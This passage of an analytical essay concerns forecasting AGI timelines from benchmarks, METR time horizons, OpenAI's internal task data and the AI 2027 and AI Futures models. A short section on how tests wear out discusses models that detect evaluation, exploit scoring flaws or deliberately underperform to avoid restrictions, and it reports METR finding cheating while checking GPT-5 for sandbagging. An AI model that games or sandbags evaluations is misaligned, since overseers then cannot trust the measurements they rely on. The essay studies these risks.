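The last test addresses the objection that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If other industries were using computers that had improved more than the statistics show, their own productivity should have jumped, but it had not. From the two positive tests, Nordhaus estimated that a singularity was about 100 years or more away. By simple extrapolation, capital's share of income would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years.

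Nordhaus (2021) published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the paper's conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way when Nordhaus made them. But the data in the 2017 version end between 2012 and 2015, before the language models that people now use for work, and the extrapolation to 2100 assumes that capital's share will keep rising in a straight line. His model doesn't imply a straight line. With a constant $\sigma$, the standard formula is

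$$\frac{\text{capital's share}}{\text{labour's share}} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\text{effective capital}}{\text{labour}}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where effective capital means capital multiplied by its productivity. Suppose that capital's share must rise from 40% to 80%. The ratio on the left then has to grow sixfold. With $\sigma$ at 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of $6^5$, or 7,776. At 14% a year this takes 68 years, roughly as in the simulation. If effective capital doubled every year, it would take 13, and with $\sigma$ at 2 as well, only about 5. The date depends mainly on how fast effective capital will grow and on an elasticity that Nordhaus could not distinguish from 1. Repeating the tests every few years would be more useful than extending their old trends by a century.

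### A metric for the advent of the singularity

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Lara, Lizcano and colleagues tried to measure progress towards the singularity objectively, without choosing a level on any test as the point of arrival. They listed nine abilities, including problem-solving, learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems. They also chose seven milestones in AI, such as Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol at Go.

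Each ability starts at a probability of 50%, on the grounds that no theorem or law of nature rules it out. Lara and colleagues then update it with each milestone, using Bayes' theorem. In terms of odds, the theorem is

$$\text{new odds of } h = \text{old odds of } h \times \frac{P(e \text{ if } h \text{ is true})}{P(e \text{ if } h \text{ is false})}$$

where $h$ is the hypothesis and $e$ the milestone. Everything depends on the fraction, which is how many times as likely the milestone is if the hypothesis is true, and Lara and colleagues assigned its values by judgement. For example, AlphaGo raised the probability for the ability to build higher intelligence out of simpler parts from 75% to 92.3%. That takes the odds from 3 to 12, so they treated AlphaGo's success as four times as likely if the hypothesis was true.

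After all seven milestones, six abilities were above 92%, one was at 60% and two were still at 50%. The average was 83.4%, which Lara and colleagues report as the probability that AGI will arrive. They add that this probability does not imply a date.

Bayes' theorem is sound, but averaging the probabilities for the nine abilities doesn't give the probability of AGI. If AGI needs all nine, its probability can't be higher than that of the least likely ability, which is 50%. If the abilities are independent, the probability of AGI is the product of the nine probabilities, which is 14%. If $h$ is instead the same hypothesis for every ability, the nine figures are conflicting estimates of the same probability.

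The metric also starts at 50% with no evidence, and in practice it can only rise, because the list contains only successes. Different programs achieved the seven milestones, so a set of narrow systems could push the score close to 100% even if none of them could do what the others do. Lara and colleagues acknowledge this gap, saying that nearly all the wicker is available but the basket is unfinished. Their number therefore reflects their confidence that AGI is possible. A forecaster who wants to know how close AGI is can learn more from the two abilities for which they found no evidence.

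### How forecasting questions define AGI

When many people forecast the same event, somebody has to write the threshold down. The forecasting website Metaculus opened one of its best-known questions in January 2020. The early text, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

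- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences whose ambiguous pronouns take common sense to interpret;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, having trained on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

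The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters about a very different machine.

| | Metaculus | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The four tests above | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks |
| Form | One integrated system that can explain its answers | A commercially available system |
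| Cost | No limit | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| Who decides | A demonstration or the developers' credible word; in a dispute, the question's author and two experts | More than half of the panel |

The median dates for the two questions are more than 20 years apart. Different people answered them, but much of the gap must come from the wording, since a system could pass all four Metaculus tests without being able to do a single job. Metaculus has in effect conceded this by retitling its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), so a machine that would have counted as AGI in 2020 now counts as weakly general.

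Precise wording doesn't prevent disputes. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) reported a claim by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that only the Atari game remained. In his account, GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT. But the question requires one model to pass every test. The Atari test may also remain open because companies have little reason to attempt it.

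The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is closer to what people care about, but nobody can check it directly, because that would mean testing a system in every office job. The panel therefore votes on whether it has been met, so panellists are in effect forecasting when their colleagues will be convinced. A footnote to the published results defines the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is higher than the 90th percentile, and "the vast majority" is less precise than 90% of tasks.

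Some differences between answers are too large for the thresholds to explain. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), the median forecast in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines doing all tasks and 2116 for automating all occupations. *Futures of Intelligence* attributes this gap of almost 70 years to the definition alone. But an occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task could take over nearly every occupation. The gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording without a definite level in mind.

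### ARC-AGI-3 as a hard case

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark with a clear human level. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, or 0.5% in the foundation's revised results. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

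The scoring formula makes progress look somewhat more sudden than it was. For each level, it divides the human number of actions by the model's and squares the result, up to a maximum score of 100%. A model that solves every level with ten times as many actions as the human baseline scores 1%. If it halves its actions three times, to 1.25 times the baseline, it scores 64%. However, most of the improvement was real. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

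The score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model keep only the notes it writes. With a second harness, which preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a forecaster had set the arrival threshold at 90% without naming a harness, it would be unclear whether Astra had reached it.

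"Human level" is also ambiguous. The Decoder described the baseline at launch as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's comparison in September used the median player who completed the level. Astra beat that median on 96% of levels with the second harness. But it would fail a cost limit like the Forecasting Research Institute's. Its cheapest run cost about $17,000, which is $128 a game even if the run covered all 135 games in the benchmark. That is about seven times what ARC Prize paid its human testers, including their bonus for finishing.

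OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the start of the AGI era, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for that was lacking.

This can look like moving the goalposts, since a sceptic who can always add another test never has to admit that AGI has arrived. In the spring, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the benchmark as an alarm for AGI, and ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Astra overtook people on efficiency within six months, and ARC Prize began planning harder tests.

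ARC Prize replies that it never meant the test to be sufficient, and that it said at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that fails ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet that definition, but one that passes may still be unable to learn many other skills that people can. On this reading, forecasters can use the benchmark to rule out that AGI has already arrived, but not to determine when it arrives.

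The record supports ARC Prize, because it stated the limitation in advance. But its definition gives forecasters no threshold, because no finite set of tests can show that a system can learn every skill.

Bayes' theorem makes the dispute more precise. Suppose someone thought in March that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by September and would be ten times as likely to pass the test as a system that wasn't AGI. A pass should raise the 10% to 53%. If the same person decides afterwards that an AGI was only 1.5 times as likely to pass, the pass raises it only to 14%. Changing the ratio merely because the conclusion is unwelcome is moving the goalposts, but other evidence can justify it. The Next Web reports that Astra initially scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, although its ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness was eight times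 as high. That is a good reason to think a system can become very good at unfamiliar games without becoming much better at everything else.

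## From test scores to real work

Premise 6 requires that scores carry over to work outside the test. This depends first on a test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability people take it to measure. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark, yet were still useless for most tasks. The models had improved a great deal, but at something narrower than reading comprehension.

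A forecaster who uses test scores needs a test with good construct validity, an estimate of how scores translate into work, and some reason to expect that relationship to last. A test might measure programming skill well without showing how much of a programmer's job a model can do. When METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, it wrote that capabilities were clearly increasing very rapidly "in some sense", but that their connection to real-world impact was unclear. The models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's job.

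### Why tests use tidy tasks

People who build benchmarks want to test many models in the same way, so they choose tasks that a program can set and score. According to Lee, this leaves out how often one workplace task depends on another and how many tasks require dealing with other people. It also leaves out the times when nobody is sure what needs doing, the goal changes partway through, or colleagues disagree about whether the result is any good.

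AI companies also prefer to train on tasks where success is clearly defined and quick to confirm. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply to other tasks, such as choosing a new research direction. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on, so benchmarks would exaggerate general progress even if no company trained for a particular test.

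### Against the METR graph

Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Some of his best evidence comes from METR itself. Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones: programs score them, they involve no other agents, resources are rarely limited, single mistakes seldom ruin the result, and the environment changes little unless the model acts. They also scored the longer tasks for "messiness", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The 30% figure describes the models of early 2025 and is now out of date, but it shows how much a success rate depends on the choice of tasks.

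Witkin also argues that METR's human times are too long, which would inflate the horizons. METR paid its testers by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most testers had little reason to hurry. METR's staff watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

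METR's paper had already answered part of this criticism. It argued that even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that could do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. METR then estimated a doubling time of seven months, so an error of that size would delay such agents by 23 months. METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, but Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the chart's creators has explained why he thinks the central findings withstand such criticism.

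Witkin replies that the errors may vary with task length. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's testers did, but could hardly speed up the shortest ones. The true task lengths would then be closer together than METR's, and horizons would have grown more slowly than the chart shows. This is plausible, but his evidence about reading instructions suggests the opposite. If a tester spends five minutes on instructions, a 10-minute task really takes five minutes, while an eight-hour task is hardly affected. Correcting for this would shorten old models' horizons by a larger proportion than new models', so growth would look faster. It is unclear which error is larger.

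A commenter on the article also cited a July 2025 METR study as evidence that the exponential trend extends beyond software engineering. But the study used other benchmarks, which can't show how well models perform at work. Forecasters need workplace data to judge that, and AI companies have recently begun to publish it.

### Agents on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives success rates for the tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand to coding agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would take, since nobody was timed doing the same work. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

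A November update, also called OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, reports how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is strong evidence that progress on benchmarks is related to real work. But OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

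Such changes could matter a lot, because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. The next table combines figures from OpenAI's summary with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The broad categories (communication, analysis and research infrastructure) may overlap with the narrower ones.

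| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

If researchers gave agents equal numbers of tasks from the top and bottom rows, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they then switched to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68% even though the agents were no better. But researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the published figures understate progress.

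Agents did worst at writing a certain kind of code, which is surprising because code is usually easier to check than an explanation. They may have struggled because this code has to work with a large existing system and run efficiently, so a program that passes a few simple tests may still be useless.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much time an agent saves. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the person redoes the failures. If checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes, the person spends an average of just under two hours per task. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is slightly over three hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

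OpenAI's researchers seem to get a lot of help from AI agents. When OpenAI asked how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. When it asked the same about their team's computing power, the median was 30%. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review, so checking it probably takes considerable time.

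### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that horizons estimated from benchmarks are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that the longest tasks models can complete with an 80% success rate are about 9 minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. The corresponding horizons he infers from benchmarks are about 6 hours and 9 hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Google has published figures for only one period, so its data can't show whether the gap is changing.

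Naam estimates the benchmark horizons in this comparison from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. He also raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible, and he says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

The two kinds of horizon may also be based on different people's working times. METR's times come from outsiders, and on METR's own code, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would take, this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. Naam acknowledges the problem but puts the difference at no more than 10-fold, which would still leave a gap of at least 3.3-fold.

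METR and OpenAI also determine success differently. METR's programs check a final result against a fixed standard, while OpenAI's classifier had to judge work that nobody designed to be scored. OpenAI's figures leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could bias the figures in either direction, depending on whether those tasks mostly succeeded or failed.

Naam compares both horizons at 80% reliability, but horizons at that level are hard to estimate. For the next table, we fitted METR's type of logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale).

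| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a benchmark horizon would have almost quadrupled over the same seven months. The gap therefore grew by about half at 50% reliability but tripled at 80% reliability, which supports Naam's claim that it is widening.

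The 80% figures are also much less certain, because they lie far outside the range of task lengths used to fit the curve. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the worse result would have made the fitted curve steeper. That would have raised the estimated 50% horizon by only 8 minutes, but the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 28.

A few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible because an instruction or a password is missing. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If its odds of success on the possible tasks halve whenever the length doubles, the impossible tasks divide its 80% horizon by four but its 50% horizon by only 1.4. Real work probably contains more impossible tasks than a benchmark whose designers have tried to remove them. This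 is why Naam's adjustment matters, and why the 80% level may exaggerate the difference in ability.

At the 50% level, the 40-hour working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. A difference between outsiders' and maintainers' times could account for the whole gap. Naam is right that a 40-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean a model can do a week of an OpenAI researcher's work, but his comparison is weaker evidence that models do much worse on real tasks than on test tasks of equal difficulty.

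### What the gap does to a date

A constant gap delays a forecast without changing the slope of the trend. Since $\log_2 33$ is about 5, closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or about 20 months at four months each. Naam says the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated real task lengths by more than 100-fold. Even a gap of exactly 100-fold would delay the forecast by only about 27 months.

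A widening gap does more damage. If benchmark horizons double every $T$ months and the gap doubles every $G$ months, the doubling time for real work, $T_w$, is given by

$$\frac{1}{T_w} = \frac{1}{T} - \frac{1}{G}$$

The next table shows how long it would take to reach an 80% horizon of one working month (167 hours) if benchmark horizons double every four months.

| Assumption | 80% horizon now | Doubling time | Months to reach 167 hours |
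|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 8.8 hours | 4 months | 17 |
| Constant 33-fold gap | 16 minutes | 4 months | 37 |
| Gap doubles every 12 months | 16 minutes | 6 months | 56 |
| Gap doubles every 5 months | 16 minutes | 20 months | 186 |

At the rate in the last row, which is close to the 80% trend in OpenAI's data, a forecast of a year and a half would become one of more than 15 years. If the gap doubled every four months, horizons on real work would not grow at all. The gap's rate of change therefore matters much more to a forecaster than its current size. A few months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks and a revised method of measurement, are not enough to establish that rate.

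Some forecasters have already allowed for a gap between benchmark tasks and real work. Naam credits the AI 2027 team with setting its levels in METR's units and recognising that real tasks might be harder. If forecasters require a one-year horizon on the benchmark because they think it corresponds to a much shorter horizon on real work, adding another 20 months would count the same gap twice.

### Tasks that need judgement

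If the gap is widening, the most likely reason is that models are improving more slowly at work that is hard to check. METR tested models on some work of this kind in its November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

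METR still found progress in designing evaluations, describing the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades are ordinal, so they show improvement but can't give a doubling time. They also don't show how far a borderline design is from a useful one. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

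This is a serious problem for forecasts of AI that does AI research without people, because that research includes choosing what to test. If judgement improves as quickly as coding, a forecast based on coding tasks will be off only by the current gap between them. If judgement improves more slowly, it will become the bottleneck, and the coding trend will be little help in predicting the date.

### How tests wear out

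A test that once predicted performance on real work can also become less informative as AI companies train newer models. The simplest cause is contamination, when test questions or their answers get into the training data. Witkin reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, which supplied 97 of METR's original 170 tasks, have public solutions. He identified 35 of the task families METR used and found public solutions for 11 and public tasks without solutions for another 10.

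Suppose a model has a true 50% horizon of 4 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. If it has memorised the solutions to a third of the tasks at every length, its measured horizon will be 12 hours, because at that length it can solve a quarter of the remaining tasks without memorisation. This overstates its horizon threefold, which is equivalent to about six months of progress if horizons double every four months. If all models had memorised the same share, contamination would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope. But models trained before the solutions appeared could not have memorised them, so contamination tends to make recent progress look faster than it was, which makes forecasts too early.

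Developers can also train for a test without seeing its answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published descriptions of its HCAST tasks, and that only 14 tasks in METR's data took between one and four hours. Most of the HCAST tasks of roughly that length involved computer security or machine-learning engineering. A company could create or buy similar tasks and add them to its training. A model trained this way may really become better at computer security, but it may not improve as much at everything else. Forecasts based on its score would then also be too early, unless they concern only the skills that the company trained.

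Faulty tasks can make models' scores too low. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score only 84%. OpenAI also found faulty tasks in a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Errors like these lower the best models' scores most, so progress seems to slow down and forecasts based on the scores come out too late.

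The same audit of SWE-bench Verified found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. This can hide the fault in the tests, because a model that has memorized the official solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. A score above 84% might therefore reflect memorization, and both rising and falling trends near the top would be hard to interpret.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If it performs better than it would in real work, or exploits flaws in the scoring program, forecasts based on its score will predict transformative AI too early. If it deliberately does badly, perhaps to avoid restrictions, they will predict it too late. The second case is more dangerous, because a capable model could look harmless until someone used it for real work.

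METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an attempt to check whether GPT-5 was strategically underperforming. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that this was unlikely, though the review also found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Reviewing a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reveals what the model is trying to do, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

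## Turning a trend into probabilities and dates

Every input to a forecast has a range of plausible values, and combining the ranges gives a much wider range of dates. If benchmark horizons are $G$ times as long as horizons on real work, the formula for the crossing date becomes

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{L\,G}{A}$$

As before, $T$ is the doubling time, $L$ is the threshold and $A$ is today's value. Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The next table uses two values for each of the other inputs. The thresholds are 160 hours (about a working month) and 6,000 hours (about three working years). The gap is either absent or 33-fold, which is Naam's estimate for OpenAI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

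| Threshold | Gap to real work | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 3 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | None | 3.3 | 10 | 23 |
| 160 hours | 33-fold | 8.4 | 25 | 59 |
| 6,000 hours | None | 8.6 | 26 | 60 |
| 6,000 hours | 33-fold | 13.6 | 41 | 95 |

All eight results start from the same measurement of the same model, yet they range from 10 months to about 8 years. The higher threshold and the gap each add about five doublings, so ignoring either causes about the same error. The doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings, so it matters most in forecasts that require many of them. Using 7 months instead of 3 adds 13 months in the top row and 54 in the bottom row. Today's value matters least, since starting from the roughly 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra would remove only 1.3 doublings, or 4 to 9 months.

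### Drawing values between the corners

Most forecasters believe in something between these extremes, which a simulation can represent. A computer picks a doubling time, a threshold and a gap at random from their ranges, calculates the date, and repeats the process thousands of times. The share of runs that give a date before a given year is the forecast probability of arrival before that year.

If the computer picks the three inputs independently, with equal percentage steps equally likely, half of the runs arrive within 38 months, and the middle 80% arrive after 23 to 60 months. Fewer than one run in 1,000 arrives within a year, because that takes three extreme draws at once. Someone who takes the 10-month result seriously must therefore think that the inputs are linked. They may well be, because if AI systems are learning general skills rather than tricks for passing tests, horizons might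 double quickly and also carry over to real work. If the three inputs always move together, the middle 80% of runs arrive after 14 to 81 months, and the median hardly changes, at 39 months.

Two forecasters can also give nearly the same median for different reasons, so the median alone doesn't show how a forecast would change with new evidence. Suppose one forecaster expects 3-month doublings, a 6,000-hour threshold and a 33-fold gap, which gives 41 months. Another expects 7-month doublings, a 160-hour threshold and a fivefold gap, which gives 40 months. If new measurements establish that horizons double every 3 months, the first forecast stays at 41 months and the second falls to 17.

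A published date may be the forecaster's most likely year rather than the median. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about AI taking over its own development, came out in April 2025. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), its overall timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that his median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by publication, but 2027 was still his most likely year. The most likely year and the median can differ by several years. If the chance of arrival is 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, the most likely year is 2027 and the median is in 2030.

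AI forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the late outcomes over a longer period. Its forecasters therefore tend to become more confident about the timing when evidence points to an early date, and can become less confident when it points to a late one.

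### Leaving room for a broken trend

In the simulation above, AI always crosses the threshold within 95 months, which is a serious fault. The formula gives a finite date for any inputs, so no choice of ranges can produce a future in which the event doesn't happen. But a war could cut off the supply of chips, governments could forbid further training, or the required ability could depend on an invention that nobody makes.

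A forecaster has to add these possibilities separately. Let $n$ be the probability that the event never happens and $b$ the probability that the trend breaks and progress continues much more slowly. If $F(t)$ is the simulated chance of arrival by time $t$, and $F_b(t)$ the chance after a break, then

$$P(t) = (1-n-b)\,F(t) + b\,F_b(t)$$

Suppose that $n$ is 10%, $b$ is 20%, and a break delays arrival by more than a decade. The chance of arrival within five years then falls from 90% to 63%, and the median arrival time rises from 38 months to 47. The average arrival date is undefined because some runs have no arrival date.

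These two probabilities can't come from the trend, because its data include no example of it ending. Forecasters have to judge them from other evidence, such as how long similar technology trends have lasted. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by one of the writers of *AI 2027*, gives a 25% chance of AGI after 2045, partly as "residual uncertainty" about being fundamentally wrong.

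### Several abilities by the same year

To estimate the chance that a given type of intelligence appears by some year, a forecaster can start by considering each factor separately. Suppose the trend for one factor points to a score of 82.5 at the end of that year, with a standard error of 10, and the type requires a score of at least 80. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the factor meets this requirement is about 60%.

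Now suppose that the type requires three factors, each with a 60% chance. If they are independent, all three cross with a probability of $0.6^3$, or 22%. If they always cross together, the probability is 60%. In a less extreme case, there is an even chance that AI research in general goes well or badly. Each factor has a 90% chance of crossing if it goes well and 30% if it goes badly, which still averages 60%. The chance that all three cross is then

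$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.3^3 \approx 38\%$$

It can also be lower than 22%. If developers can improve one factor only by making another worse, the three might never cross together.

Test scores help somewhat in choosing between these cases. Krakauer's general factor, which remains after allowing for release dates, suggests that factors tend to rise together. But a forecast depends on whether the errors in predicting them are shared. A shortage of computing power would probably delay all three, while a failure to invent long-term memory would delay only one. A good simulation therefore draws the shared influences once per run and the separate ones for each factor. It must also count only the runs in which a single system has all three abilities, since the model that is best at programming may not be the best at mathematics.

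Many current forecasts include the superhuman AI researcher as a milestone. therandomarchivist, in *2027*, summarises the definition as an AI that completely automates coding and matches the research judgement of the best human AI researcher. Judgement is harder to measure than coding. On a benchmark called TasteVal, performance has recently doubled about every 3 months when measured by the computing power needed for experiments, but it doubles every 14.6 months when measured by the quality reached on a fixed budget. If AI needed three more doublings to match the best researchers, that would take about 9 months on the first trend and 44 months on the second. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his preferred year for AI that fully improves itself from 2028 to 2027 after seeing new results on research judgement and scientific creativity.

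### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* came with simulations of when AI would become a superhuman coder. One simulation extended METR's time horizons and gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique that attacked this curve in particular.

The objection is that such a curve goes to infinity at a fixed date, so the starting point has little influence on the forecast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 45 months in total. A model with a one-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours after 31 months. A model with a one-second horizon, 3,600 times shorter, would get there only 10 months later. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. titotal argued that neither METR's data nor the team's reasoning justified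 that shape, and also found places where the code did not match the published description.

The authors acknowledged and corrected some of the errors, but they defended the curve. They thought that someone who can do a one-year project needs few new skills to do a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. They also argued that an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Elsewhere they said their dates allowed for the faster trend of 2024–2025 and for AI speeding up research before it could fully replace programmers. Kokotajlo noted that the scenario was nearly finished before METR's paper appeared.

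The critique is right about the evidence. Nothing in the data of early 2025 showed that doubling times had begun to shorten or that 10% was the right amount, though doublings probably do get easier at some task length. Kokotajlo's remark also suggests that the METR trend was not the main reason for choosing 2027.

### The AI Futures Model

The same group, now the AI Futures Project, replaced its simulations in December 2025. The new model rests on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A model trained with twice the computing power and methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. The calculation runs as follows:

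1. Forecasters enter how fast they expect computing power and the number of human researchers to grow.
2. They use time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.
3. As effective compute approaches that level, AI takes over more of the coding.
4. With further growth, AI also acquires "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments.
5. Better coding and taste speed up research on training methods, which raises effective compute and returns the calculation to step 3.

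Suppose an Automated Coder needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If computing power grows fourfold and training methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and reaches that level in 2.8 years. If help from AI makes progress on methods 1.5 times as fast, it takes 2.3 years. If, even with that help, computing power only doubles each year, perhaps because chips are scarce, it takes 3 years, which is longer than with neither change.

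The model produces a date for each of several milestones, with a distribution around it. According to 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the December version put the Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that this version predicts full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the previous one did. 一色 attributes the delay to physical limits such as electricity and chips, while the AI Futures Project attributes a significant part of it to expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

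The people who built the model adjust its dates using their judgment. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and the AI Futures Project reports that he moved it to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. In August the group added other ways to set the threshold, and its dates became slightly earlier. These personal adjustments may improve the forecasts, since the model leaves out a lot, but they mean nobody can reproduce the final dates by running the code.

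### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a much smaller version with only eight parameters, which METR describes as a simplified AI Futures Model. Its core is two equations:

$$f = \sigma\!\left(v \ln \frac{CS}{E_{50}}\right), \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{H}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

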